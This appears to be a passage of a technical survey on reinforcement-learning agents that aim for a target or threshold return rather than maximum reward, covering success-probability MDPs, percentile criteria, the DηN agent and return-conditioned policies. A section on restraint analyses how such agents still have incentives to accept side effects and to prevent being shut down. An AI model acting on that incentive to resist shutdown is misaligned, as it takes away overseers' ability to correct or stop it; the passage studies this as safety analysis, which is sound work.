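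We can treat each pair (s, x) as a state of a larger MDP, in which the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful episode. The expected return in this MDP is the probability of success, so any standard algorithm for maximizing expected return can solve it.

### A game with two rounds

Suppose that in each of two rounds the agent can take 4 for sure or gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 3 on average, so a maximizer takes the 4 twice and ends with 8. The recursion gives the following choices and success probabilities for a threshold-seeker:

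| Still missing | One round left | Two rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either action, 1 | Either action, 1 |
| Up to 4 | Take the 4, 1 | Either action, 1 |
| More than 4, up to 8 | Gamble, 0.3 | Take the 4, 1 |
| More than 8, up to 10 | Gamble, 0.3 | Gamble, 0.51 |
| More than 10, up to 14 | Either action, 0 | Either action, 0.3 |
| More than 14, up to 20 | Either action, 0 | Gamble, 0.09 |

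With a threshold of 8, the agent takes the 4 twice, as the maximizer does, and always succeeds. With a threshold of 10, taking the 4 first would leave the agent 6 short with only one gamble left, so it would succeed with probability 0.3. It does better to gamble first and, if it loses, gamble again, which succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

The right action in the second round depends on how much more the agent needs to reach the threshold. It should take the 4 if it needs 4 more and gamble if it needs 10 more, even though the game is in the same state in both cases.

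The recursion also requires the probability of each possible reward, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation requires only the average. If a designer replaced the gamble in the model with a sure reward of 3, its average, the maximizer would behave as before, but the threshold-seeker would calculate that it had no chance of reaching 10.

### Why the current state is not enough

In this game, an agent with a threshold of 10 could gamble twice regardless of its winnings and still succeed with probability 0.51, because after a win the second round doesn't matter. Xu and Mannor give an example where ignoring the total lowers the probability of success. The agent first gains or loses 1 with equal probability. It then chooses between action a, which leaves the total unchanged, and action b, which adds 1 or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The goal is to finish with a total of at least 0.

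If the agent always chooses a, it succeeds only when it gained 1 at the start, which happens half the time. If it always chooses b, it succeeds when b gives a reward of 1, which also happens half the time. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between a and b also succeeds half the time. But an agent that chooses a after a gain and b after a loss succeeds every time after a gain and half the time after a loss, so its overall probability of success is 0.75. Xu and Mannor proved that the state, the time and the accumulated reward are all the information an agent needs to maximize its probability of reaching the threshold.

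Unlike an ordinary policy, an agent that relies on its running total has to keep track of its rewards after training ends, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out. A learned model of the rewards could replace the real signal, but an agent trying to reach a threshold would need a model that distinguishes a won gamble from a lost one, not one that estimates 3 for both.

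### From gambling to decision processes

In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who wants to reach a certain fortune before going broke. For even-money bets that the gambler is more likely to lose than win, they proved that "bold play" is optimal, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Suppose a gambler with $50 needs $100 and can bet on red at an American roulette wheel, which wins 18 times in 38. Staking the whole $50 succeeds 47% of the time. Betting $1 at a time succeeds about 0.5% of the time, because the house edge applies to many more bets. Someone who wanted to maximize expected wealth would not bet at all.

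The state here is already the gambler's fortune, so there is no need to track past winnings separately. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) extends this kind of problem to general processes in which the agent must reach a target set before entering a forbidden one. It formulates the problem as maximizing an expected total reward and solves it by dynamic programming.

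*Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes* (White, 1993) considers discounted returns in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. It derives the optimality equation, proves that an optimal stationary policy exists, and gives algorithms for finding one. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, and here the rule depends on the state and the remaining target. One of the algorithms, value iteration, starts with the success probabilities for zero steps and applies the recursion repeatedly. White proves that the results converge to the correct probability for every state and every target.

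An endless episode has no final step to work backward from, and the equation can have several solutions. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, so its return is exactly 10. If its target is 10, its next remaining target is (10 − 1)/0.9, which is also 10. The equation then reduces to W(10) = W(10), which 0 satisfies as well as the correct answer, 1. Bouakiz and Kebir (1995), in *Target-level criterion in Markov decision processes*, proved that the true success probability is the largest solution. They also proved results relating the endless problem to finite-horizon versions.

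According to Kira and Fujita's *各期間毎に目標をもつ多段決定過程*, a Japanese paper on decision processes with a goal for each period, Wu and Lin (1999) pointed out flaws in earlier papers and extended the theory to countably many states and rewards. For finite horizons, they proved that some deterministic policy based on the time, the state and the remaining target is optimal. They also proved that the lowest attainable probability of failure, as a function of the threshold, is a distribution function. (They counted a return equal to the threshold as a failure.) In the two-round game, the lowest probability of failure is 0 for thresholds up to 8, then 0.49 up to 10, 0.7 up to 14, 0.91 up to 20, and 1 beyond that. No single policy has this return distribution, because the policy that never fails at a threshold of 8 always fails at 10.

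### Percentile criteria

A designer can also fix the probability and maximize the threshold that the return reaches with that probability. For example, with the probability fixed at one half, the agent maximizes its median return. In finance, such a percentile of the return is called the value-at-risk.

Filar, Krass and Ross (1995) studied percentiles of the long-run average reward. In this case the agent doesn't need to track a running total, because any finite sum of past rewards has no effect on the long-run average. If the agent eventually gets stuck in one of several parts of the environment, the probability of reaching a target average is the probability of getting stuck in a part whose average meets the target. They used this decomposition to find the highest attainable percentile and a policy that achieves it, and left the discounted case as an open problem.

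Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, solve the finite-horizon case through a series of threshold problems. Their algorithm calculates the current policy's percentile, then looks for a policy with the best chance of exceeding that level. If the chance is high enough, the new policy has a strictly better percentile and the algorithm repeats. Otherwise, the current policy is optimal.

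Suppose we want the highest median in the two-round game and start with the maximizer, whose median is 8. Gambling until the first win gives the best chance of exceeding 8, which is 0.51. Because this is more than one half, that policy's median is higher, at 10. The best chance of exceeding 10 is 0.3, so the algorithm stops.

### How hard the problem is

Xu and Mannor wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated the criterion for finite-horizon or discounted MDPs, but White, Bouakiz and Kebir, and Wu and Lin had already done so. Xu and Mannor added an analysis of computational complexity, proving that the problem is NP-hard. This means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also give a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one.

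The proof turns the knapsack problem into an MDP. In the knapsack problem, each item i has a value vᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the question is whether some selection of items has total value at least V and total weight at most W. In the MDP, the agent considers the items one by one. Skipping an item has no effect. Taking item i gives a reward of vᵢ, but the agent survives only with probability 1/2^wᵢ, and otherwise suffers a loss too large to make up. The survival probabilities multiply, so the weights add up in the exponent. For example, taking items with weights 1 and 2 leaves a survival probability of 1/2 × 1/2² = 1/2³. The agent can therefore reach a return of V with probability at least 1/2^W exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution.

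The problem is this hard only when rewards are large or finely graded. If all rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and the episode has T steps, the larger MDP has about 2TK states for every original state, and the agent can solve it in time polynomial in its size. Xu and Mannor tested the method on a machine that wears out through four states, with 20 time steps and replacement costs of up to 5. The larger MDP then has about 800 states, but it would have about 80,000 if costs were measured in hundredths. They computed one policy for each cost limit from 5 to 9. In 1,000 simulated runs per policy, each had the best chance of staying within the limit it was computed for.

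When rewards are fractional, the algorithm rounds them. For any ε > 0, it finds a policy at least as likely to reach V as any policy is to reach V + ε, in time polynomial in 1/ε. The guarantee uses two thresholds because a tiny increase in the threshold can sharply lower the chance of reaching it. For example, a policy that always returns exactly V never reaches V + ε.

Discounting makes exact calculation harder, because dividing by γ at each step keeps producing new values of the remaining target. *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Toyonaga and Nakao, 2000) computed upper and lower bounds on the success probability for a task with three states and three actions. After eight rounds of value iteration, the success probability for one starting state, as a function of the target, already had 10,857 jumps. The bounds were within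 0.003 of each other, but the discount factor was 0.05, which makes rewards after the first few steps almost irrelevant.

### Learning to reach a threshold

*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) applies Q-learning to pairs of a state and a remaining target. The test task is to cross a grid of roads with random travel times before a time budget runs out. In a five-by-five grid, the agent learned to go down from the central junction if less than about 17 units of time remained and right otherwise. The Q-table covers every remaining budget, so a user can change the deadline without retraining, but learning the table took 20 million episodes. A neural-network version trained in 44 minutes on a ten-by-ten grid and in 16.5 hours, or about 800 million steps, on a sixty-by-sixty grid.

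Farhi's update multiplies the next value by γ but doesn't divide the remaining target by it. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, each additional step lowers the score by 1%, so the agent doesn't quite maximize its probability of success. It would choose a route with 8 roads and a 94% chance of arriving on time over one with 10 roads and a 95% chance, since 0.94 × 0.99⁸ is 0.867 and 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ is 0.859. Setting γ to 1 would remove the problem.

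According to Xia and Pan, *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) gives a method for learning to maximize a percentile of the discounted return without a world model, and proves that the method converges.

Other work treats the probability as a constraint. In Xu and Mannor's version, the agent maximizes its expected return among the policies that reach the threshold with at least a stated probability. Randomizing can raise the expected return under this constraint. Suppose the agent in the two-round game needs at least a 0.15 chance of reaching 10. It can take the 4 in the first round and gamble half the time in the second, for an expected return of 7.5. The best deterministic policy that meets the constraint has an expected return of 7.

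In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) study how much data an agent needs to learn when it must keep its total discounted cost within a budget with high probability. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from samples. It then calculates the probability of exceeding the budget by a recursion on the remaining budget, assuming at each step the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. It rounds costs up and the budget down, so that rounding errors make it more cautious.

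Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is proportional to

|S| · |A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With this much data, the agent's policy satisfies the constraint with high probability, and its return is within ε of the best policy that satisfies a rounded version of the constraint with a margin of ρ. Lu and Yi proved that no method can do substantially better. The number of possible remaining budgets does not multiply the requirement, because what the agent learns about a transition applies whatever its budget. The theorem assumes that each action has only a few possible consequences and that a solver can find a nearly optimal policy in the larger MDP, which may itself be hard.

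In a simulated power network with a battery, Lu and Yi allowed a 15% chance of exceeding a limit on line overloads. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, their method found the best policy in all 60 trials. A method that instead limits the average overload, tightly enough to guarantee the same 15%, produced no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Even with perfect knowledge, it would lose only about 0.2% of the return.

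### How much restraint a threshold provides

If rewards can't be negative, an agent that has reached its target has no reason to collect more, because its score can't improve. But all actions then score equally, including harmful ones, so the designer still has to add a secondary criterion or end the episode. The same is true when the target is out of reach. If rewards can be negative, the agent still has reason to avoid losses that would take its return back below the target.

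An agent that is behind can be reckless. In the two-round game with a threshold of 10, it ends with nothing 49% of the time, whereas the maximizer always gets 8. The criterion ignores the size of a failure, so the agent would turn down a sure 9 for a gamble with a 1% chance of winning 10 and a 99% chance of losing 1,000. *Stochastic Target Hitting Time and the Problem of Early Retirement* (Boda, Filar and colleagues, 2004) applies the criterion to a retirement fund, choosing investments to maximize the probability that the fund exceeds a target before its owner retires. If such a fund were far behind shortly before retirement, the criterion could favor the riskiest investment available, although a retiree would much rather miss the target by a little than by a lot.

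The more serious problem for safety is that the agent still maximizes its probability of success. Raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% improves its score, and side effects don't lower the score unless they affect the reward. This incentive disappears only when success is certain, as in the game with a threshold of 8. Success would rarely be certain in a realistic world model, because a sensor might be wrong or somebody might interfere.

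Unlike SatisfIA's planner, a threshold-seeker can't offset the risk of a shutdown by collecting more in other episodes, because a surplus in one episode doesn't make up for a failure in another. If there is a 30% chance that someone will switch the agent off before it has collected anything, it has at most a 70% chance of success unless it prevents the shutdown.

A designer could instead require a success probability of at least 0.95 and use a safety criterion to choose among the policies that meet this requirement. The constrained agents of Xu and Mannor and of Lu and Yi maximize expected return under such a constraint, which brings back the original problem. Once the running total is part of the state, SatisfIA's planner could also aim for a range of probabilities, such as 0.95 to 0.97. This would remove the incentive to pursue the last few percentage points, but the agent would have to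 fail at least 3% of the time, on purpose if necessary.

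## Steering the return that is actually obtained

Maximizing the chance of reaching a threshold takes no account of how far the return falls short or overshoots. If the return G should be close to a target c in every episode, a more natural goal is to minimize E|G − c|, the expected distance between them. Ávila Pires and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, developed planning methods for this and similar goals and tested a deep-learning agent based on them.

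### The return distribution and the stock

Ordinary action values are not enough for this goal because they are averages, which can't distinguish a sure return of 10 from a coin flip between 0 and 20. The agent needs the return distribution, which gives the probability of every return that can follow an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that distributional reinforcement learning models this distribution and not just its expected value.

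The agent also needs to know its remaining target. It records this with a minus sign in its stock z, which starts at −c and changes with each reward r:

z′ = (z + r) / γ.

Suppose γ is 0.5, the target is 3 and the first reward is 2. The new stock is (−3 + 2)/0.5 = −2, because the remaining 1 has to come from later rewards, which count half as much.

If G₀ is the return of the whole episode and Gₜ the return from step t onward, then

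z₀ + G₀ = γ^t · (zₜ + Gₜ).

The left side is the amount by which the episode misses its target. The factor γ^t is the same for every action available at step t, so the agent can minimize the expected miss of the whole episode by minimizing the expected size of zₜ + Gₜ.

Suppose the agent's last choice is between a sure 4 and a coin flip between 0 and 10. If it still needs 8, the sure 4 would miss by 4 and the coin flip by 5 on average, so it takes the 4. If it needs 10, the sure 4 would miss by 6 and the coin flip still by 5 on average, so it flips the coin. If it needs 12, every outcome falls short, so the action with the highest average return also has the smallest average miss. An agent whose target is above every return it can reach therefore maximizes average return, as an ordinary agent does.

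### When the method provably works

The planning method works backward, as value iteration does, but stores a distribution of the return G for each combination of state and stock z. It can handle goals of the form "maximize the expected value of f(z + G)". Choosing f(x) = −|x| minimizes the expected distance from the target.

If episodes have a limited length and there is no discounting, the method finds an optimal policy for any such f, provided the expected rewards are bounded. With discounting, it also matters that the agent judges misses from step t, where they differ from the original ones by a factor. Shrinking all misses by γ must not change which of two policies the agent prefers. This holds if, for some α between 0 and 1,

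f(γx) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(0).

Distance satisfies the condition with α = γ, since halving the miss halves the penalty. The chance of landing within 0.5 of the target does not satisfy it, because scaling can move a miss from outside the tolerance to inside. With γ = 0.5, for example, a miss of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4.

For endless episodes with discounting, the proof also requires f to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the return changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Distance meets this condition too, so after n rounds of planning, the agent's expected miss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times γ^n. Squared distance and the chance of exceeding a threshold are not Lipschitz continuous, so the guarantees cover them only when episodes have a limited length.

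Ávila Pires and colleagues show how planning can fail when the goal is a return above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, and at each step the agent can either end the episode with a reward of 1 or wait and get nothing. Any plan that eventually ends the episode succeeds, so waiting one more step always looks as good as ending the episode now. An agent that plans this way at every step waits forever, and its return never rises above 0.

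*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that without the stock, even planners that use whole return distributions can optimize only a small family of goals exactly, and distance from a target is not one of them. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Moghimi, Coache and Ku consider episodes of known length. They let the policy depend on the time as well as the stock, and no longer need the condition on scaling.

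### From a deep Q-network to DηN

Planning requires a model of the environment. The agent DηN (pronounced "din") learns from experience instead, like the deep Q-networks (DQNs) that Dumas used. It differs from a DQN in three ways:

- A DQN's network takes only the state as input. DηN's network also takes the stock, which passes through a small extra layer before the network adds it to its processed image of the state.
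- A DQN predicts one number for each action. DηN predicts many quantiles of the return, 128 per action in the gridworlds. For example, the return has a 25% chance of falling below its 25% quantile.
- A DQN picks the action with the highest value. DηN adds the stock to each predicted quantile, applies f and picks the action with the highest average.

With a stock of −4, an action with predicted returns of 3, 4, 4 and 5 has an average miss of 0.5, and an action with predicted returns of 0, 0, 8 and 8 has an average miss of 4. DηN therefore ranks the first action higher, although a DQN would rate the two equally.

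DηN trains the network by taking the quantiles for the best action in the next state, given the new stock, then multiplying them by γ and adding the reward. It then moves its earlier prediction toward the result. DηN borrows quantile prediction from an existing agent, QR-DQN, but the stock and the way it chooses actions are new.

In the gridworlds, each training episode started with a random stock between −10 and 10. The researchers found this essential because the network has to learn what to do at many different stocks. Random starts also let a user change the target after training by changing the initial stock.

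### Hitting targets in a gridworld

The main test used a four-by-four grid with no randomness. The agent starts in the top-left corner. It gets 2 for every step that ends in the top-right corner and −1 for every step that ends in the bottom-left corner. The discount factor was 0.997. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained the agent 30 times, for about 2 million steps each time, and ran each trained agent for 200 episodes per target. The last column of the table gives a plan that would produce nearly the same return, along with the plan's discounted value.

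| Target | Average return | Plan with a similar return |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.95 | Four 2s, then one −1 (6.949) |
| 5 | 4.98 | Three 2s, then one −1 (4.976) |
| 3 | 3.00 | Two 2s, then one −1 (2.997) |
| 1 | 1.01 | One 2, then one −1 (1.012) |
| −2 | −1.85 | Two −1s (−1.985) |
| −4 | −3.96 | Four −1s (−3.958) |
| −6 | −5.92 | Six −1s (−5.920) |
| −8 | −7.87 | Eight −1s (−7.869) |

Most of the misses therefore result from discounting applied to sensible plans. Still, the agent did not always choose the best plan available. For a target of 7, collecting five 2s and then three −1s would return 6.996, but this takes 15 steps, close to the 16-step limit on training episodes.

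The 95% confidence interval for the target of −2 runs from −1.99 to −1.59, while the intervals for the other targets have no visible width. The numbers would fit 28 training runs that found the plan with two −1s and two runs that collected nothing.

The researchers also checked whether the agent could repeat a return that was certainly attainable. They gave the return from each evaluation episode back to the same agent as a target and measured the new miss, which was below about 0.03 every time.

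In another grid, the only reward was the 2 in the top-right corner, and γ was 0.5, so the agent had to arrive late to get a smaller return than usual. Its return matched all five targets, from 1 down to about 0.06, to two decimal places. With a target of 0.25, its stock starts at −0.25 and doubles every step, to −0.5, −1 and −2. The reward of 2 would then cancel the stock exactly, so the agent should enter the corner on its fourth step, one step later than it could have. The agent can time this from its stock alone, without counting steps.

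### Trading speed against a minimum return

DηN can also combine several goals. In one experiment it had to finish quickly while collecting at least a stated return, with a penalty of 50 times any shortfall. A short route to an exit took three steps but lost almost 6 points, while a longer one took five steps and lost none. To collect a positive return, the agent had to detour to a corner that gave a reward of 1 per step.

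| Minimum return | Steps an optimal policy needs | DηN, penalty weight 50 | DηN, penalty weight 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most 10 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| 1 | At most 8 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| −6 | 3 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| −7 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

The agent mostly took routes of the right kind but was too cautious. With a minimum of −6, the short route was allowed, yet the agent rarely took it. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspected that small errors in the predicted shortfall, multiplied by a weight of 50, outweighed the time saved. When they raised the weight to 500, which should hardly affect an optimal agent, DηN became even more cautious and, with a minimum of 0, now collected points it didn't need. Dumas's agents were similarly sensitive to inaccurate estimates.

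### When the stock drifts out of reach

DηN failed more seriously in a test of risk aversion, where it had to maximize the average of its worst returns, such as the worst 10%. The agent is given no target for this goal, so it chooses its own initial stock by trying 256 values and comparing the predicted results. Errors in these predictions sometimes led it to choose a stock at which all actions had the same score, so it moved at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ at every step made its negative stock more and more negative, until no future return could make up for it. Some episodes ended with a return of 0, which was a poor result at any level of risk aversion.

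This failure didn't appear in the target-return tests, but the stock grows the same way there. At γ = 0.997, it doubles in about 230 steps if the agent receives no rewards.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid the growth by leaving out the division by γ, although the agent still discounts its predictions of future returns. They have no proof that combining an undiscounted stock with discounted predictions is sound, but the version with a discounted stock performed much worse. Their agents control simulated robots and maximize reward within a cost budget rather than seeking a target return. The stock tracks how much of the budget remains.

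Their results also show how controlling the average differs from controlling each episode. In a driving task with a cost budget of 25, an agent required only to keep its average cost within the budget averaged 24.4 but exceeded the budget in 36% of episodes. An agent penalized for any excess in each episode averaged 11.0 and exceeded the budget in 9%. Its return was slightly lower, at 33.3 compared with 34.0.

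### What chance makes impossible

Both target-return gridworlds were deterministic, as was the version of Pong used to test DηN. When rewards are random, the agent can use its stock to correct for luck, but only while it has choices left. For example, the robot described earlier, which gets 0 or 2 apples by chance, would always finish with its target of 2 if it minimized distance, but it never finishes with 2 under SatisfIA's planner.

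If chance affects the return after the agent's last action, the agent can't correct for it. It can only choose which gamble to face, and the best choice may have an average return that differs from the target. For example, an agent that has a target of 10 but chooses a certain 8 every week leaves the household 20% short in the long run. An agent that controls the expected return would avoid that shortfall.

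Knowing the stock doesn't guarantee a sensible response to bad luck either. In another grid, DηN had to maximize the average of its best returns. The riskiest route had three cells, each with an even chance of giving no reward, so always following it would return 0 in one episode out of eight. The most risk-seeking version of the agent returned 0 in only about 3% of episodes, but it didn't recover deliberately. After a first reward of 0, it could no longer reach the very high return it was aiming for, so all actions tied and it moved at random, which often took it to a cell with a guaranteed reward.

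### Homeostatic goals

Animals have to keep quantities such as body temperature and water close to certain levels, called set points. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) define the reward for an action as the amount by which it reduces the distance from the set points, and prove that seeking this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. Under this definition, water is rewarding to a thirsty animal, but drinking too much has a negative reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies the same definition to artificial agents.

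Ávila Pires and colleagues treat this as a target problem with one stock for each quantity. Their planning method can minimize the overall distance from several set points, but DηN can't minimize the straight-line distance because it predicts each quantity separately and ignores how they vary together. DηN can minimize the sum of the separate distances. A designer can also penalize only deficits, since an animal that has eaten too much doesn't normally try to make itself hungry.

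The match with biology is loose. Discounting makes an existing deficit grow at each step, somewhat like hunger, but a stock of exactly zero stays at zero until the next reward. The goal also concerns only the final total, so without discounting an agent could let a deficit become very large as long as the deficit was gone by the end.

### Whether this counts as not maximizing

The homeostatic reward gives an exact answer to how a target-seeker of this kind relates to a maximizer. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that minimizing the expected distance from a target is the same as maximizing the expected discounted sum of a new reward,

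|z| − |z + r|,

which is the distance removed by each step. Suppose the target is three apples and there is no discounting. Each of the first three apples earns 1, and a fourth would earn −1. An ordinary Q-learning agent that sees its stock and gets these rewards has the same optimal policies as the target-seeker.

The agent therefore still maximizes a score, but not the original reward. Not maximizing the original reward rules out some bad behavior, such as collecting apples without end. But like the threshold-seeker, the agent will accept any side effect that its score omits, even to reduce its expected miss from 0.02 to 0.01, and it has a reason to prevent a shutdown.

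A secondary safety criterion can choose only among policies that tie for the smallest expected miss. In SatisfIA's deterministic apple task, many schedules hit the target exactly and therefore tie. When returns depend on chance, most such ties disappear. A designer can restore some of them by penalizing only returns outside a range, say 12 to 16 apples, which the method can do by using one stock for each end of the range. The agent would still do whatever it could to make a return outside the range less likely or less extreme.

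One goal in the paper, that the return never fall below zero, is not equivalent to maximizing any expected reward, even with the stock in the state. All policies that guarantee this are equally good, and all others are equally bad, whether they fail 1% of the time or always. The planning method can handle this goal in episodes of limited length, but DηN can't, because it works only with expected scores. A designer can choose any policy that provides the guarantee, but if none does, the agent has no reason to prefer a small risk of failure to a large one.

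## Policies told which return to produce

DηN estimates the returns of every action and compares them with its target. A return-conditioned policy takes the target as an input and chooses an action without that comparison. To build one, developers label past episodes with the returns they produced and train a model to predict the agent's action from the state and the return that followed. They then enter the return they want, and the model predicts an action for it. The training is supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate labeled examples. It tends to be more stable than Q-learning with neural networks because the labels don't change during training.

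### From commands to the Decision Transformer

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed swapping the usual inputs and outputs. The agent takes a desired reward and a time limit as input and produces an action, whereas an ordinary value function takes an action and predicts reward. Any stretch of experience can serve as a training example. If an agent collected 7 points over 20 steps, its first action in that stretch is an example of how to collect 7 points in 20 steps, whatever the agent was trying to do. A single run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. Schmidhuber also describes commands to collect *more* than a stated amount. To train the agent on these, the designer labels a stretch with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward it earned.

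*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives a reward of 2 and leads to a second state, where the only action gives a reward of −1. An agent told to get a return of 1 takes the first action if the command specifies one step and the second if it specifies two.

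In their experiments, Srivastava and colleagues used commands mainly to reach high returns. Their agent alternated between acting and training, kept only its best episodes so far, and received commands for returns at or somewhat above the average of the best. They point out that by the end of training, the agent may no longer follow commands for low returns, because it encountered low-return episodes only at the start.

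*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) traces the idea to Schmidhuber and to a 2019 paper on reward-conditioned policies by Aviral Kumar and colleagues. The idea became popular with *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each action from the desired return and the past states and actions. The model learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes.

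Most of these methods label each step with the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. When the policy runs, the user supplies the first value and the agent subtracts each reward it receives, so its input is always the remaining target, as in Dumas's hard updates without discounting. *RvS* (2021) uses the average reward per remaining step instead of the sum.

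### What the ideal model learns

Suppose the data are unlimited and the model fits them perfectly. Write β(a | s) for how often the data contain action a in state s, and P(g | s, a) for the share of those cases in which a return-to-go of g followed. As Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show with Bayes' rule, a policy asked for g takes action a with probability

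π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where P(g | s) is the share of all visits to s that led to g. For continuous returns, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities.

The return-conditioned policy can therefore take any action that led to g in the data, with probability proportional to how often it did so, whereas a threshold-seeker always takes the action with the best chance of success. P(g | s, a) also depends on how the agents in the data acted after taking a, and they may have acted badly.

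An ideal policy of this kind chooses only actions that have produced exactly the requested return, even if another action reliably comes close. Suppose one action always yields 0.9 and another yields 1 or −6 with equal probability. If the requested return is 1, the policy always takes the second action, whereas an agent that minimizes its average distance from 1 would take the first. A real network would probably be less rigid, because it treats nearby returns similarly.

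The formula also limits how far the policy can depart from the data. Since P(g | s, a) is at most 1, no action can become more than 1/P(g | s) times as likely as it was in the data. If a tenth of the visits to a state led to the requested return, an action taken 1% of the time in that state gets a probability of at most 10%, and an action never taken there gets zero. The effect is similar to SatisfIA's use of distance from a default policy, but the designer doesn't have to add a separate criterion. The limit is looser for rarer returns, and it doesn't help if the data are full of harmful actions or if a trained network extrapolates to a return it has never seen.

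### How luck misleads the policy

A simplified version of an example from Paster and colleagues shows the main weakness of the method. One action always returns 1. Another is a gamble that returns 1 or −6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. The data contain both actions equally often, so two thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 come from the safe action and one third from winning gambles. A policy told to produce a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17, even though always choosing the safe action would return 1.

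The result depends on how often the agents in the data gambled:

| Gambles in the data | Gambles when asked for 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 33% | −0.17 |
| 90% | 82% | −1.86 |

More data of the same kind would not help, because the model would only learn these proportions more precisely. The episodes labeled 1 would still include all the winning gambles and none of the losing ones.

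Sometimes the requested return is itself a poor choice. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always yields a return of 10, while another has a 1% chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing. When asked for 100, the policy always chooses the second action and gets an average return of 1. A threshold-seeker with a threshold of 100 would do the same. Here the user can fix the problem by asking for 10.

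In other cases no request works well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a good action that is rare in the data and a bad one that is common. Suppose the good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and makes up 10% of the data, while the bad one gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%. A policy asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time, because both produced the same number of successes in the data. Its average return is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for always taking the good action. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, makes the average even lower.

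### Which requests the policy can fulfill

Paster and colleagues proved a condition for when a policy trained this way fulfills a request every time. Given everything that has happened so far, each possible next state must be as likely in the recorded episodes with the requested outcome as it is in the data as a whole. The gamble violates this condition, because it succeeds half the time overall but always succeeds in the episodes with a return of 1.

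The theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit, a policy that sees the entire history of the episode, and a requested return that appears in the data. It describes only what the imitating policy achieves. In the gambling example, a different policy could get a return of 1 every time by avoiding the gamble.

An earlier version of the theorem required the policy to see only the current state, and Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. In it, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and is asked to make the two choices match. A policy that doesn't remember its first choice will fail half the time, even though nothing in the environment is random. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem in response, though they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

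In a deterministic environment, the ideal policy always produces the requested return if the data contain an episode with that return from the same starting state. The policy takes an action only if some recorded episode took that action in the same state and then collected the remaining target. The reward and next state will match those in that episode, so the data also contain an episode that collected the new remaining target from the new state. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the total return matches the request.

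Brandfonbrener and colleagues extended the analysis to environments that are almost deterministic. They assume that:

- at every step, the reward or the next state differs from its usual value with probability at most ε;
- from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the episodes in the data have the requested return;
- the agent subtracts each reward from its request;
- each reward lies between 0 and 1, and an episode has H steps.

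With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

For example, suppose an episode has 10 steps, returns range from 0 to 10, a tenth of the recorded episodes have the requested return, and one step in 1,000 goes differently than usual. The shortfall is then at most 1.2. If one step in 100 goes differently, the limit is 12, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the highest possible return. The theorem also puts no limit on how far the return can exceed the request, which would matter to someone who wants a particular return.

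The dependence on ε/α is unavoidable. Suppose there is only one action, which gives a return of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. When ε is small, the environment is almost deterministic, but a policy conditioned on a return of 1 will almost always get 0.

### What the data leave out

With limited data, the trained policy also falls short of the ideal one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, its average return is lower by at most

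(C/α) · H² · [ (log(|Π|/δ)/N)^(1/4) + √ε′ ].

N is the size of the dataset, |Π| is the number of policies that the model can represent, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the agents in the data did, and ε′ measures how well the best available policy fits the data. The requested return must now have a frequency of at least α in every state, not just at the start, and the model's predicted probabilities must not be too extreme. Halving the first error term takes about 16 times as much data because of the fourth root, and more data does not reduce the second term.

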